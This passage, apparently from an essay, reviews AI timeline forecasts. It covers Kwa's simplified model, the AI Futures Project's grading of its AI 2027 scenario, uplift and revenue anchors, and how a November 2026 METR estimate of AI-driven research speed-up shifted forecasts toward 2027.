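Kwa's sensitivity analysis, which varies one parameter at a time and redraws the others from their ranges, also shows that v matters a great deal. β does too, and the other parameters have modest effects. Even the split between labour and compute hardly matters, because both grow quickly. To get a median after 2036, a forecaster would need to assume both slow automation and rapidly diminishing returns.

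### Agreement between relatives

Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. Removing 25 of the parameters doesn't change the general picture of very powerful AI in the early 2030s. But the smaller model doesn't provide an independent estimate of the date, because Kwa derived it from the larger one and took the parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around. If forecasters in this small field share a mistaken belief about how quickly automation follows from better AI, both models will contain it.

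With too little automation before 2025 for a backtest, only later events can expose such a mistake.

### Grading the scenario

The team's first check was on the scenario, not the simulation. For each prediction about 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast reality had moved compared with *AI 2027*. Some of the results were:

| Quantity | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
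| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Their overall figure of 65% of the predicted pace depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so they averaged within categories first. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation run that matches the scenario, but 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the team had shared widely. titotal had already pointed out that the simulation didn't produce that graph.

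The worst result was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. The blog Second Thoughts notes that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, uplift reached only 17% of the predicted level. Much of the gap arose because the team lowered its estimate for early 2025 after a METR trial in which programmers were slower with AI tools. Team members now think uplift in late 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the year.

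By August 2026 the team's estimate had risen to 70–90% of the predicted pace. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the team had dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where the scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario's writers should also have expected a pace below 100%, since 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and their median dates were later.

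### Uplift and revenue as anchors

The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives to time horizon for deciding when the milestone arrives.

They prefer coding uplift, which they first present as a separate model with three parameters, in which uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20-fold uplift. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model forecasts an automated coder in May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the full model's median,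 adds only three or four months. This low sensitivity to the threshold is an advantage over time horizon, where nobody knows which value would be enough for an automated coder.

The measurements of uplift are weak. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from another survey. Self-reports may also be too high. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR considers this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as the team derived from the surveys after a correction, the automated coder would arrive in November 2027 instead.

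The other new anchor is revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess what revenue a company would have when it first achieves an automated coder.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But each forecaster had guessed the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project admits that the forecasters' existing views may have subconsciously biased these guesses. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing uplift values. The anchors also share a simulation of how effective compute grows, so an error in it would affect all three dates.

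### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August forecast, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

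This was the first serious test of the AI Futures Model on the feedback loop it was built to represent, and the model did badly. But METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold, and if the true value was near 1.3-fold, the model's error was much smaller.

Kwa's model appears to share the error. In its equations, AI multiplies the pace of software progress by (1/(1 − f))^α, which is about 1.2 in November 2026 at the midpoints of the parameter ranges. The multiplier reaches 1.7 only if all the relevant parameters are near the favourable ends of their ranges. The earlier agreement between the two models therefore did not rule out both being too slow.

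In response, Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded every simulated run that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. They compared the result with several simple extrapolations. The milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matching runs only | February 2027 |
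| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the capabilities index, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported levels of automation, extended | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The simulation gives the earliest date, partly because it includes further acceleration, which the straight lines leave out. But fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's August runs had a speed-up that large. The new date therefore comes from parameter combinations that the forecasters had considered improbable, in a model they now think was wrong. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast became later. The team's analysis of what went wrong is preliminary, but all the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development.

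AI may not have caused the speed-up. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Anthropic may have benefited later from the same kind of training. If so, the filter selected runs for an effect that didn't occur.

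Davidson argues that if AI labour caused the faster progress, better models add more labour than expected, and if it didn't, research effort must be producing more capability than expected. These explanations change different parameters and lead to different forecasts for the following years, but a single observed speed-up isn't enough to tell which is correct.

A model with 33 parameters at least lets people argue about specific numbers. titotal could find the errors in the 2025 version because its assumptions were in published code. A forecast from intuition can't be checked that way. The August version also simulates how the leading model is trained, so the team can estimate what would happen if governments limited the compute available for AI development. They couldn't estimate that from a trend fitted to release dates. The extra parameters have not yet been shown to improve predictions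 of when a milestone will arrive. In August the full model and the three-parameter uplift model gave similar dates for the automated coder, and by November the forecasters expected a more advanced milestone before either date.
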